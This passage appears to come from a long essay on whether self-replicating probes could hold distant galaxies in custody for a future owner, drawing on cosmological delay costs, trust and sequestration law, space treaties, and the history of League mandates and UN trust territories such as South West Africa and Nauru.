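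If that is right, most of the 20 billion reachable galaxies will go to somebody else whatever people do. Delay then costs a larger share of a much smaller total. When two frontiers approach each other at the same speed, a delay of *T* on one side moves the meeting point back by the distance that side covers in *T*/2. If the meeting would have come after *m* years, the share of volume lost is about

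$$\frac{3T}{2m} .$$

By delaying a million years, a civilisation would lose 0.75% of its eventual galaxies if the meeting is 200 million years off, and 0.075% if it is 2 billion years off. These losses are 40 and 4 times the loss from cosmic expansion over the same period. A century's delay would lose less than one part in a million. A civilisation due to end up with 30 million galaxies would lose only one about every 40 years.

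Sandberg calculates that if other civilisations are expanding, most of the galaxies a fast launch can win are at about the typical distance between civilisations. The nearest galaxies are few and probably still free, and the farthest will probably be taken before any probe arrives. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites modelling by Olson that puts the distance to other expanding civilisations at around a billion light-years. The review describes these civilisations as hypothetical, and no survey has found one.

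All such numbers depend heavily on how we reason from the fact that we exist. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use one theory of how to do this, while other researchers have started from different ones. The empty sky is also weaker evidence of absence if expansion can be inconspicuous. A search of infrared data from the WISE satellite found no obvious case of a galaxy whose inhabitants turn most of its starlight into waste heat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that this is evidence against conspicuous civilisations but much weaker evidence against machines that spread without using much energy. A custodial fleet that built little would also be hard to see, so people could not rule out that someone else had already launched one.

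A society also could not wait to launch until it saw another expanding civilisation. Ord shows that when the first light from a civilisation advancing at half the speed of light reaches an observer, the civilisation has covered half the distance to them. The warning time approaches zero as the civilisation's speed approaches that of light. The civilisation could also delay all visible activity until the light could no longer escape its final territory, so that nobody outside would see it coming.

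Aliens increase the loss from long delays, but the loss from a few centuries of deliberation would still not be serious. Custodial probes would also face aliens who had never agreed to the custody terms.

### Extinction before launch

The risk of extinction is a much stronger reason to hurry than the expansion of the universe. If each year carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that permanently ends the ability to launch, waiting a century reduces the number of galaxies a society can expect to reach by one part in 10,000, about 5,500 times the loss from expansion. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the reduction is nearly 10%.

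That danger counts in favour of custody only between the first possible launch and the decision about ownership, because no ownership policy can help with a catastrophe that strikes before anyone can launch. If AI helps people decide in a few years, that period is short.

If a catastrophe killed everyone at home, custodial probes would survive but never receive the decision they were waiting for, so their default rule would determine what happened to the galaxies they held. If the rule was to keep holding them, nobody would benefit. The launch would save something of value if the probes were instead programmed to recreate human beings from stored data or to hand the galaxies to some other heir, but programming them that way would amount to choosing an owner before the launch.

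Settling a few hundred stars in the Milky Way could provide this kind of insurance without reaching billions of galaxies. Ord observes that independent settlements make a civilisation harder to destroy, just as a species outlives its individual members. These settlements could later launch a fleet of their own, and they would lose almost nothing even if they waited a million years. They would also be close enough to exchange messages with home within centuries or millennia. They would not protect against a disaster that can spread from star to star, such as a hostile AI with its own probes, but a custodial fleet might not be safe from that either.

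Rushing can also increase the danger that an early launch is meant to avoid. Bostrom argues for putting safety before speed, and Ord calculates that going more slowly for a year is worth it if that improves the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. A rushed launch would give engineers less time to test each probe's AI and negotiators less time to agree on its default rule. Sandberg warns of major waste if settlers lose contact with one another before good ground rules are in place, since nobody could enforce new ones afterwards.

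## Holding a region without owning it

Ground rules for settlers would first have to establish whether a probe's presence in a galaxy means that its senders own the galaxy or are only holding it for someone else. Courts have long made this distinction for checked coats, disputed land and family money, and much of their law carries over to galaxies.

### Possession, title and the arrangements between them

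Possession is physical control of a thing, with or without title to it. A borrower and a thief can both possess a bicycle, but the owner keeps title and can demand the bicycle back from either. A cloakroom attendant has custody of a coat, so the attendant must keep it safe and return it, and may not wear it.

In a trust, one person (the trustee) takes title to property but has to manage it for another (the beneficiary). If a grandmother leaves money to an aunt in trust for a grandchild's schooling, the aunt can invest it and pay the school fees, but she cannot spend it on herself. Launching probes "in trust" is a looser use of the word, because the probes' operators would have no title to the region.

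Escrow is narrower because everyone knows from the start who the parties are and what event will release the money. A house buyer, for example, pays a deposit to an agent, who passes it to the seller if the sale goes through and returns it if the sale collapses.

Sequestration is a way to hold disputed property. For example, two sisters who both claim their mother's piano might leave it with a neighbour until a court decides. The Revised Laws of Saint Lucia, under *Conventional Sequestration* (2023), allow this for land as well as movable things, and the French Civil Code's *Sequestration* chapter has nearly the same rule. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Conventional sequestration; definition* (2003) also covers things to which the rights are "uncertain", so it doesn't require a dispute.

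Sequestration is the closest legal arrangement to a custodial probe. When a court appoints the custodian, the rules in *Judicial Sequestration* (2023), also in the Revised Laws of Saint Lucia, require the custodian to care for the property as a prudent administrator would, give regular accounts and deliver the property to whoever wins. The custodian may not lease it to any claimant, even indirectly. But sequestration assumes that the claimants exist and that a court can choose between them. Many of the people with an interest in a distant galaxy have not been born, and no court has authority over it.

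A trust is better suited to unborn beneficiaries, since people often leave property to future grandchildren. But under the Vermont Statutes Online's *Creation, Validity, Modification, and Termination of Trust*, a trust usually begins when an owner transfers property to a trustee or declares that he now holds it as one. Nobody owns a galaxy, so nobody can do either. The builders could put their probes in trust, but not the places the probes are going. Vermont also recognises trusts created by a statute or court order, and a treaty could do the same for galaxies. The best fit is therefore an arrangement created by treaty that combines the duties of sequestration with the kind of beneficiaries a trust allows.

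### Beneficiaries nobody can name yet

A private trust ordinarily needs a beneficiary whom a court can identify, because otherwise nobody could complain if the trustee kept the money. Vermont allows beneficiaries who can only be identified in the future, so great-grandchildren qualify. "Whoever humanity eventually chooses" is a harder case, because it gives a court no description to check a claimant against.

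One solution is to give someone the power to choose the beneficiaries. California's *Probate Code section 15205* (1990) allows a trust without named beneficiaries if the trustee or somebody else has this power. Vermont allows a trustee to choose from an indefinite class, but the power fails if the trustee does not use it within a reasonable time. The property then goes to whoever would have received it if the power had never existed, and for a galaxy there is no such person.

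Charitable trusts are a wider exception because they need a purpose that benefits the community but no particular beneficiary. The state's attorney general can sue a trustee who strays from that purpose. Holding galaxies for everyone, including future generations, could plausibly qualify, though nobody has tested the idea in court. If a charitable trust's purpose becomes impossible or wasteful, a Vermont court can redirect the property to a similar purpose, and the property does not ordinarily return to the donor. The same rule for galaxies would prevent the builders from profiting if the custody failed.

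Noncharitable trusts with no beneficiary usually have a time limit. Illinois ends them after 21 years, under the section of its Compiled Statutes titled *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. Vermont has the same limit in effect, because it won't enforce them for longer than 21 years. The matching section of the Arizona Revised Statutes allows 90 years. Legislators are sometimes willing to change the limit. Florida's was 21 years in the Florida Statutes of 2021 and is 1,000 years in the Florida Statutes of 2026.

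England and Wales also limit how long property can be held for a future owner. Under the UK Parliament's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, a future interest in a trust must normally pass to someone within 125 years, and courts strike the gift down only once it is clear that this cannot happen. The Ministry of Justice's notes on the Act give the example of a gift "to the first person to land on Mars". A gift of a galaxy to an owner chosen later has the same form. Property that passes from one charity to another is exempt from the limit, but the Act generally stops a charitable trust from accumulating its income for more than 21 years.

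A probe sent to a galaxy 5 billion light-years away would take 6 billion years to arrive, far longer than any existing legal limit on trusts allows. Legislators could extend the limit, but the reason for having one is harder to address. According to the Ministry of Justice, English courts developed the rule against perpetuities to curb one generation's control over how later generations use property, and holding a galaxy in trust for longer than the Earth will exist is an extreme case of such control. It is tolerable only if the founding generation sets rules for keeping the galaxy and leaves open how it will be used.

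All these exceptions also depend on an attorney general or court appointee who can enforce the trust. If a galaxy is too distant for a probe to report home, nobody on Earth could discover a breach, let alone correct it. The law can still supply good terms, but compliance would depend entirely on the probe.

### What the treaties allow

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law for places beyond the Earth (reprinted in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs). Article II bars states from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, reads this as applying to every region of space, however far away. States may land, build and use local material, but doing so does not give them sovereignty over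 the ground.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state retains jurisdiction and control over any object on its registry, and over the people aboard, wherever the object goes. Ownership of the object does not change either, even for "objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". Haqq-Misra points out that states can extend their jurisdiction into space in this way without claiming territory.

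Self-replication greatly widens the gap between the two articles. Suppose a probe takes apart an asteroid and builds 10,000 copies of itself. The state that launched the probe has an obvious claim to the copies, which contain all of the asteroid's useful material, even though it could never have claimed the asteroid itself. The treaty's drafters did not say who owns a machine made entirely from local rock. If the builder does, a state could come to own most of the solid matter in a galaxy without claiming any territory.

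Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need a state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Haqq-Misra expects supervision to be difficult even for long missions to Mars. Read literally, the article would bar private probes from landing in most of the reachable universe, because no state could supervise what they did there.

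The treaty has 118 parties but, as Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) complain in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, it has little power of enforcement and no way to settle disputes conclusively. A party can leave on a year's notice, so a state could launch its fleet, give notice the same day and be out of the treaty three years before the probes passed the nearest star. The state might still have obligations because, according to Haqq-Misra, most legal scholars regard the treaty as a source of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

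States have already tried to rule out ownership in space first and settle the use of its resources later. Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, which applies only within the solar system, placing equipment on or below the surface creates no right of ownership. Its parties also promised to set up an international regime for natural resources when mining was about to become feasible. Only a handful of states ratified it, none of them spacefaring. Haqq-Misra attributes this failure partly to the agreement's description of the Moon as the "common heritage of mankind", which would have obliged spacefaring states to share their gains. Powerful states may refuse to postpone a decision if they can already predict the likely outcome.

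Antarctica is the more encouraging precedent. Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty*. Seven of them claimed territory, and Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes that some of the claims overlapped, while the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim". Article IV did not require any government to give up its claim or basis of claim, or to recognise anyone else's. It also says that no activity "while the present Treaty is in force" can support, weaken or create a claim. A country can therefore run a research station for decades without strengthening its claim to the land under it.

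Two details of the Antarctic Treaty would cause problems if a galactic treaty copied them. The freeze on territorial claims has no stated effect after the treaty ends, so a state might then argue that its decades of activity support a claim. Also, a country that joins later can take part in the decision-making meetings only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Under a similar rule in space, the states that could afford probes would decide who got the galaxies.

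### Whether custody counts as appropriation

A custodial probe arguably breaks Article II because keeping everybody else out of a galaxy for billions of years is most of what an owner would do, whatever the probe's operators call it. The treaty also guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and Article II's ban on appropriation "by any other means" leaves little room for appropriation under another name.

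The defence is that appropriation means taking something for oneself. The law review article *Precarious Possession* explains that, in the civil-law tradition, true possession requires both detention (physical control) and *animus*, the intention to hold the thing as one's own. A tenant or a cloakroom attendant has only the first, and Louisiana calls such a person a precarious possessor. Ordinarily, someone who openly holds land as an owner for long enough acquires title to it, which civil lawyers call acquisitive prescription. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Precarious possessor; inability to prescribe* (1982), this never happens for a person who holds on another's behalf, nor for anyone who inherits that person's whole position, a description that copies of a probe would fit well. The code's *Presumption of precariousness* (1982) presumes that a depositary holds for someone else, even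 if he secretly wants the property for himself.

This status can end in two ways. Under the code's *Termination of precarious possession; commencement of prescription* (1982), a custodian can start the period required to gain title by telling the person he holds the property for that he now holds it for himself. A probe too far away to report could never give that notice, so its operators could never gain title under this rule. The second way is more dangerous because a custodian who could not gain title himself could enable someone else to gain it. Under the code's *Particular successor of precarious possessor* (1982), someone who takes over the property through a sale or other transfer of ownership possesses it for himself, and the period starts running in his favour at once.

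The defence works for a probe that lands, surveys the place and leaves most of it alone, but it is weak for one that shuts everyone out, because those excluded lose access whatever the custodian's intentions. A custodian could avoid most of the conflict by letting visitors travel and do research, and stopping only those who try to take territory or use it up. It would then be protecting the rule in Article II. But the treaty does not appoint any state to police that rule, and Article IV forbids military bases and fortifications on celestial bodies. A custodian would need a new treaty to use force or to turn settlers away.

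Even lawful custody might give the holder an advantage. Barentine and Venkatesan warn that under the present treaty the first countries to arrive tend to take the best sites, and latecomers have to work around them. A claimant with a million factories in a galaxy would start negotiations from a strong position, even if everyone agreed that it had no title to the galaxy.

### Draft custody terms

No government has published custody terms for a galaxy. A set built from these laws could read as follows.

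1. The probe holds the region for whoever a valid decision names, including people not yet born.
2. The probe's builders and operators have no title to the region, and no length of custody gives them any.
3. Building, launching or running a probe neither supports nor weakens anyone's claim, and gives nobody a larger say in the decision. This remains true of everything done during custody, even if the treaty behind these terms lapses.
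4. The probe uses only what it needs to keep itself working, guard the region and receive instructions. Whatever it makes from local material, including copies of itself, passes to the eventual owner with the region.
5. The probe lets anyone visit, study and inspect. It leases nothing to any claimant, and it stops attempts to take the region or use it up.
6. The probe records what it uses, builds and prevents. It reports home while reports can still arrive, and gives the owner the full record.
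7. Every copy carries these terms. Neither the probe nor its operators may transfer the region, or control of the probe, except as a valid decision directs.
8. When a valid decision arrives, the probe hands the region over. If none has arrived by a stated date, it follows the default rule.

The rule that local products go with the region is meant to close the gap between Articles II and VIII. Without it, the builders could hand over a galaxy but keep every factory in it. The limit on use comes from the Moon Agreement, under which a station may occupy only the area it needs. That limit is vague for a probe, whose expansion can always be justified as necessary, so a working version would have to set numerical limits on how much a probe may build.

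Everyone must be able to tell when the stated date arrives. The temperature of the background radiation that fills space would be a better standard than a fast probe's own clock, because it falls as the universe expands and a probe at rest in its galaxy could measure it. After a flight of 10 billion years at 99% of light speed, the probe's clock would show only about 1.4 billion years.

### If the beneficiaries never agree

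In ordinary sequestration, disagreement can last indefinitely. The custodian cannot leave before the dispute ends unless every interested party consents or, in Saint Lucia, a court finds sufficient cause. A court-appointed custodian there can seek release after three years, but that only changes who looks after the property. If the same rules applied to a galaxy, a single holdout could keep the probes guarding it until the stars burned out. People who think space should stay empty could get their way by refusing every proposal.

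That is why the draft has a stated date and a default rule. Illinois law similarly sends what is left of an expired purpose trust first to whoever the trust document names. But a default also affects the talks before it, because a bloc that will get 40% of a region if talks fail has no reason to accept 30% in a settlement.

The draft should let a valid decision cover part of a region, so that claimants could settle ownership of the galaxies they agree on and leave the rest in custody. Vermont similarly lets a trustee divide one trust into several if no beneficiary loses by it.

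Claimants might also turn to violence. Under the Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023), if one party violently obstructs the custodian, the other can apply for provisional possession. This rule deters violence when there are two claimants, but with 200 it gives them a reason to stage attacks in a rival's name. The custodian's replacement should therefore be another neutral party.

### If the region holds native life

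The draft assumes that people on Earth are entitled to decide who gets the region, which is false if intelligent beings already live there. When Britain colonised Australia in 1788, it treated the land as though nobody owned it, although people had lived there for tens of thousands of years. Australia's High Court did not reject that doctrine until 1992. A probe that held an inhabited planet for a future human owner would repeat the mistake, even if it kept careful accounts.

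The law offers less for simpler life. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies, and Haqq-Misra notes that the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, sets stricter cleanliness standards for missions to places that could host native life. These rules limit what visitors may bring but give the life there no legal standing. A Vermont trust can benefit an animal directly, and a court can appoint a person to enforce it, but the animal must be alive during the settlor's lifetime.

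The draft therefore needs another clause: *The probe stays off any world that has life or may have it, and takes its material elsewhere. No decision made on Earth can transfer a world with intelligent inhabitants.* This would put very little of a large galaxy off limits. Even if one star system in a million had life, the probe could leave all of those systems alone and still hold 99.9999% of the stars.

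It is hard to know where life exists. Microbes under several kilometres of ice would be invisible from orbit, and landing to look for them could contaminate the place. Custody of a galaxy 5 billion light-years away could also last more than 14 billion years, three times the present age of the Earth. In that time, a barren planet could develop life, which could become intelligent. The probe would have to keep checking, and its AI would have to judge what counts as life without being able to consult anyone at home in time.

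People have not resolved the moral question of whether microbes alone should permanently bar humans from claiming a world. The extra clause leaves this question open by keeping the probe away from worlds with life during custody, while allowing a later decision to cover those with no intelligent inhabitants.

### If people move in

Settlers could reach a region under custody in their own ships. The draft instructs the probe to stop anyone who tries to take the region, but it does not cover people who are already there. Space law would make it hard to turn them away. States must give astronauts all possible assistance in an emergency, and the Moon Agreement adds a duty to offer shelter in stations to anyone in distress, which would include people whose ship had used up its fuel on arrival.

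Settlers would also differ legally from the probe because they would hold land for themselves. The rule that stops a custodian from gaining title by lapse of time would therefore not apply to them. Article II stops a state from claiming sovereignty through them, but their home state would keep jurisdiction over their ship under Article VIII. A claimant could therefore try to secure a galaxy by sending a few thousand volunteers and waiting for their claim to strengthen over time.

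Removing the settlers might be possible in the first year. After ten generations, it would mean expelling people from the only home they had known for something their ancestors did. League of Nations mandates and UN trust territories raised a similar problem because people lived there while somebody else held the territory. But if the probe gave the settlers the region, everyone would have a reason to race there.

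A workable compromise is to let people who settle during custody keep their homes and a fixed allowance of material and energy, but give them no title to the rest of the region. The eventual owner would take the region subject to their right to stay. The allowance has to be fixed because need grows. If a million people used energy at today's average rate per person and increased their use by 1% a year, they would need the whole output of a star like the Sun in about 4,000 years.

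The settlers should have a say in the decision about ownership, as other people do, but the size of their settlement should not increase their sponsor's share of the region. Otherwise a claimant could win the region by sending the most colonists. The probe should not govern the settlers. Its job is to protect the region from being used up, and if it also ran their courts or chose their leaders, its operators would gain power over the settlers as well as control of the region.

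## What trustees did with League mandates and UN trust territories

Governments have held places in trust before. After the First World War, the victors took Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. Instead of annexing them, they put 16 territories under states that promised to govern for the inhabitants' benefit. Nearly all of that land now belongs to independent countries. But South Africa kept one territory for 24 years after the UN dismissed it as trustee, and three governments mined away much of another.

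### The League's mandates

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, ran the first system. Its rules are in *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, republished by the United Nations. The article described the welfare of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as "a sacred trust of civilization". Under it, "advanced nations" would govern these peoples as the League's trustees, or mandatories. The article recommended choosing trustees for their resources, experience or geographical position, but most mandates went to countries whose troops were already there.

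Mandates fell into three classes. The A mandates covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria, which the League provisionally recognised as independent nations in need of advice. Trustees governed the B mandates, mostly in Central Africa, directly, but had to suppress the slave trade, give other League members equal trading rights and build no fortifications or military bases. The C mandates were South West Africa and several groups of Pacific islands, which the League considered too small, remote or thinly populated to stand alone. A trustee could govern these under its own laws as "integral portions of its territory", as long as it kept the safeguards for the inhabitants.

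South Africa later argued that a C mandate was close to annexation. The International Court of Justice (1971) rejected this argument and recalled that the victors had assured Germany in 1919 that trustees would "derive no benefit from such trusteeship".

Each trustee sent the League's Council a yearly report, and a Permanent Mandates Commission examined it. The commission never sent inspectors, so it relied heavily on what trustees chose to tell it. In 1923 the League began to accept petitions from inhabitants. Petitioners had to send them through the government they were complaining about, which could attach its own comments (International Court of Justice, *International Status of South-West Africa*, 1950).

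The League Council normally needed unanimity, and a trustee could vote on questions about its own mandate. A trustee could therefore block any decision against it, although the International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966) records no known case of one doing so. Council members preferred to negotiate until the trustee agreed.

### The UN's trust territories

The UN Charter of 1945 created a trusteeship system to succeed the League's mandates. Under the United Nations' *Chapter XII*, a territory entered the system only through an agreement that its trustee accepted, so mandates did not transfer automatically. The trustees of ten former mandates agreed, and Italy became trustee of its former colony of Somaliland, making 11 trust territories. New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Trusteeship Council* lists seven in Africa and four in Oceania.

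Trustees now had to lead each territory towards self-government or independence, according to its people's freely expressed wishes. A Trusteeship Council supervised them. Under *Chapter XIII* of the UN Charter, half its members administered trust territories and half did not, and it decided by simple majority, so no trustee had a veto. The council could receive petitions, and it could send visiting missions at times agreed with the trustee. Its members were arguably less independent than the League's supervisors. According to a judge's comparison reported by the legal organisation AALCO, the League's commission consisted of independent experts, while the UN's council consisted of government delegates.

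The Charter also let a trustee have all or part of a territory designated a "strategic area". The Security Council supervised these areas, so the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union could each veto decisions about them. The only strategic area was the group of Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan. The League had banned military bases in territories like these, but the Charter let trustees use local facilities and volunteer forces for defence.

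| Group | Territories | How trusteeship ended |
|---|---|---|
| A mandates | Iraq, Transjordan, Syria, Lebanon | Independence, complete by 1946 |
| A mandate | Palestine | Britain left in 1948 without an agreed successor |
| B mandates, then trust territories | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, French Togoland, French Cameroons | Independence, 1960–1962 |
| B mandates, then trust territories | British Togoland, British Cameroons | Joined neighbours after votes, 1957 and 1961 |
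| C mandates, then trust territories | Western Samoa, Nauru, New Guinea | Independence in 1962, 1968 and 1975, New Guinea as part of Papua New Guinea |
| C mandate, then strategic trust | Pacific Islands | Split into four, 1990–1994 |
| C mandate only | South West Africa | Independence as Namibia, 1990 |
| Trust territory only | Italian Somaliland | Independence as part of Somalia, 1960 |

The Trusteeship Council suspended its work in November 1994, after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent. The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* describes all 11 trust territories as having become independent or joined a neighbouring country by choice. This slightly overstates the record, because the Northern Marianas, part of the Pacific Islands territory, voted to join the United States, its trustee.

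### South West Africa

South Africa received its mandate over South West Africa in 1920 and governed the territory much as a province. In April 1946, as the League was closing down, South Africa's representative told the League's Assembly that it would ask the UN to recognise the territory as part of South Africa. Later that year, its government told the UN that it had consulted the inhabitants. The UN General Assembly refused the request in December. South Africa gave up formal incorporation but would not accept trusteeship. In 1947 it promised to keep sending reports, but it then stopped sending them.

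South Africa argued that the mandate had lapsed with the League. In its 1950 opinion, the International Court of Justice answered that South Africa's authority over the territory came from the mandate and would have lapsed with it, so South Africa could not keep the authority without the duties. By twelve votes to two, the Court also held that the UN had inherited the League's supervisory role, because supervision was still needed and the UN had an organ that did similar work. All 14 judges agreed that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone.

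But the judges also decided, by eight to six, that South Africa had no duty to place the territory under the new trusteeship system, because an agreement requires consent. South Africa, the trustee least willing to accept supervision, could therefore stay under the older, weaker kind, and it refused even that. Three years later the General Assembly complained, in a resolution quoted on the case-law site WorldCourts, that the inhabitants had lost the international supervision the Covenant had envisaged.

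The 1950 opinion was advisory, so Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, brought a case in 1960 to get a binding judgment. In 1966 the International Court of Justice split seven to seven, and its president's casting vote decided the case against them. The Court reasoned that trustees had owed their duties of good government to the League as a body. It held that individual members had enforceable rights only in matters such as trade, so Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The Court acknowledged the objection that this might leave nobody able to demand that the trustee do its duty, but said judges could not invent a right just because it would be useful.

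Three months later, the UN General Assembly's *Question of South West Africa* declared the mandate terminated and placed the territory under the UN's direct responsibility. According to South African History Online's *UN ends SA mandate over South West Africa*, the vote was 114 to two, with South Africa and Portugal opposed and Britain, France and Malawi abstaining. South Africa rejected the resolution and stayed in the territory.

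By 1971 the International Court of Justice had changed course. Its *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) records a vote of 13 to 2 that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that it had to leave. The Court accepted that the General Assembly could not force it to leave, and told other states how to avoid helping it stay. They were to make no treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, send no diplomats there, and avoid business that would entrench South African rule. They could still recognise births, deaths and marriages registered under that rule, because refusing would have hurt the people the policy was meant to protect.

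South Africa kept control of Namibia for another 19 years. By the late 1980s it was under economic sanctions and had spent two decades fighting Namibian guerrillas, as well as Angolan and Cuban troops in Angola. A 1988 agreement linked its withdrawal from Namibia to Cuba's from Angola, the UN supervised an election in 1989, and Namibia became independent in 1990.

### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru is a small Pacific island that once had thick deposits of phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed in July 1919 on how they would run the island and mine it, before the League conferred the mandate in December 1920. According to the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992), an enterprise under three commissioners, one from each government, mined the phosphate, while Australia always appointed the administrator who governed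 the island. Most of the phosphate went to Australian and New Zealand farms at well below the world price.

Nauru became a trust territory in 1947, and its people used the safeguards that came with the new status. In 1965 their local council gave a visiting UN mission a memorandum demanding that the three governments restore the mined land. The mission's members replied that they were not experts, and they made no recommendation. The General Assembly told the trustees to restore the island, and repeated the request a year later, adding "irrespective of the cost involved". In the Trusteeship Council, Liberia proposed a resolution making the trustees pay, but the council did not adopt it and instead expressed an "earnest hope" for a solution.

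The Nauruans took over the phosphate industry under an agreement of November 1967 and became independent two months later. They accepted responsibility for land mined after 1 July 1967, when they began to receive the net proceeds. They wanted the three governments to restore the land mined before then, about a third of the island.

Nauru sued Australia in 1989. Australia argued, among other things, that the UN had released it as trustee by ending the trust without recording any unpaid debt. The Court rejected this argument in 1992. Everyone involved in ending the trust had known that the dispute was unresolved, so ending it did not extinguish whatever rights Nauru had. The two countries then settled, so the Court never ruled on whether Australia had done wrong.

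The Pacific Islands Treaty Series' *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993) gave Nauru A$107 million, with A$57 million due within about a year and the rest over 20 years, adjusted for inflation. The settlement came 28 years after the Nauruans complained to the visiting mission. Australia admitted no responsibility, and Nauru gave up all further claims against the three governments. The Independent reported that Nauru had sought up to A$120 million. Because Australian prices had risen about sevenfold since 1966, the settlement was worth roughly a sixth of the A$91 million estimate for the restoration that the Nauruans had cited that year.

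### The Pacific islands under Japan and the United States

Japan seized Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator in 1914 and later received them as a C mandate, which banned fortifications. It announced in 1933 that it would leave the League and left in 1935, but it kept the islands, arguing that the victorious powers had granted the mandate and the League only supervised it. Japan kept sending annual reports for a few years. The League had no procedure for removing a trustee, and no member was willing to use force.

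It is still uncertain how early Japan broke the ban on fortifying its mandated islands. In the early 1930s the Mandates Commission asked why Japan was spending so much on harbours there, and the Japanese representative said they were for trade. Japan let few foreigners in to check. Historians who later studied Japanese records have mostly concluded that openly military construction began only around 1939, although earlier harbours and airfields were useful to the navy. In December 1941, Japan launched attacks from the islands. An inspector in 1935 might have found only a harbour larger than trade required, and a probe's factories and launchers would be just as ambiguous.

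The United States took the islands during the war and became their trustee in 1947. It tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands until 1958. In 1954, after fallout from a hydrogen bomb made islanders ill, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council asked for better precautions, and the tests continued.

Most of the islands eventually chose "free association", under which they govern themselves and the United States handles their defence. Palau's constitution required a three-quarters majority for any agreement that let nuclear weapons in, and a series of votes from 1983 fell short. Palauans then lowered the threshold to a simple majority and approved free association in 1993. The islanders had a real choice, but the United States, as trustee, kept the military access it had wanted from the start.

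### Votes, deadlines and a failed handover

The process went more smoothly in two British territories in West Africa. In 1956 the people of British Togoland voted under UN supervision, and 58% chose to join the neighbouring Gold Coast, which became Ghana the next year. The two halves of British Cameroons voted separately. The northern half chose in 1959 to postpone its decision. In 1961 it voted to join Nigeria, and the southern half voted to join Cameroon. The United Nations' *Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories (1945-1999)* lists all three mergers.

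Even these votes depended on choices someone else had made. The UN counted Togoland as a single unit, so the south, where most voters wanted to stay separate, had to accept the north's choice. In Southern Cameroons, voters could choose Nigeria or Cameroon but not independence, and armed separatists there have been fighting Cameroon's government since 2017. A vote on who should own a galaxy would raise the same problems of which voters to count together and which options to put on the ballot.

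Somaliland was the only trust territory that started with a fixed end date. Its agreement gave Italy ten years from 1950, and Somalia became independent slightly early, in 1960. One case cannot prove that deadlines work, especially since Italy had just lost a war and could not bargain for more time. But it suggests that a trustee finds it harder to argue that a territory is not ready for independence when the agreement already sets the date.

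Britain could not reconcile Jewish and Arab claims to Palestine, and it made things worse by announcing that it would leave in May 1948. The UN proposed a partition that Jewish leaders accepted and Arab leaders rejected. Fighting broke out before the British left and grew into a war between states. If a custodian's departure date arrives before the claimants agree, they may try to improve their positions by force. A probe that could stay in place indefinitely would avoid this problem, unlike a government that wants its soldiers home.

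### Why some trustees let go

Outside scrutiny alone did little to restrain a determined trustee. Nauru had annual reports, petitions, a visiting mission and two General Assembly resolutions on its side, but the trustees still handed over the land unrestored. The mission lacked expertise, and better inspectors might have made a stronger case, but they could not have forced anyone to pay to restore the land.

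The courts helped only those who had standing to sue. Nauru got its settlement because it had become a state and Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The people of South West Africa could not sue, and the 1966 judgment barred other states from suing for them. Custody terms that impose duties on a trustee therefore need to name who can enforce those duties.

The trustee's own interest explains more of the pattern. South Africa bordered South West Africa and had settlers and diamond mines there, Nauru supplied cheap fertiliser, and the Pacific islands had sites for military bases. Britain had much less to gain from keeping Togoland. But there were only 17 territories, and a few governments ran most of them, so other explanations are possible.

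Trust status may also have contributed less to the good outcomes than the table suggests, because ordinary colonies were becoming independent at the same time. The UN lists French Togoland and the French Cameroons as becoming independent in 1960, the same year as nearly all of French West and Equatorial Africa. Angola and Mozambique, ordinary Portuguese colonies, became independent in 1975, 15 years before Namibia. The general withdrawal from empire probably did more than supervision to end trusteeship.

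The mandate did keep ownership open. South Africa ran South West Africa for 70 years without gaining title to it, and the territory still had its separate status when South Africa left. The law was much better at preventing possession from becoming title than at controlling what the possessor did. For galaxies, this supports the clause in the draft custody terms under which no length of custody gives the builders title. It gives less reason to expect a trustee to hand over a region in good condition or on time.

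### How a galaxy would differ

The worst harm in these cases fell on people who lived in the territory. An uninhabited galaxy has nobody to oppress, so a bad custodian there would mainly deprive its future owners. But inhabitants also told the supervisors what was going wrong. The Nauruans, for example, could show a visiting mission their ruined land. Nobody would be present to notice if a probe used up ten thousand stars, and most probes could never report home, so the checking would have to happen before launch. The League and the UN instead appointed trustees with little scrutiny and relied on watching them afterwards.

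Distance would also remove the pressures that eventually worked on South Africa. Refusing to recognise its rule mattered because South Africa wanted trade, diplomatic relations and a legal right to be there, and it left when staying became too expensive. A probe with a galaxy's worth of raw material would need none of these things. Governments could impose sanctions on the builders, but the builders might be unable to recall the fleet.

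The main argument for using a probe as trustee is that engineers could in principle build one with no interests of its own. A government acting as trustee answers to its country's farmers, settlers and navy. A probe with no use for phosphate would have no reason to delay the handover. If trustees' interests were the main cause of failure, such a probe would be a large improvement over any government.

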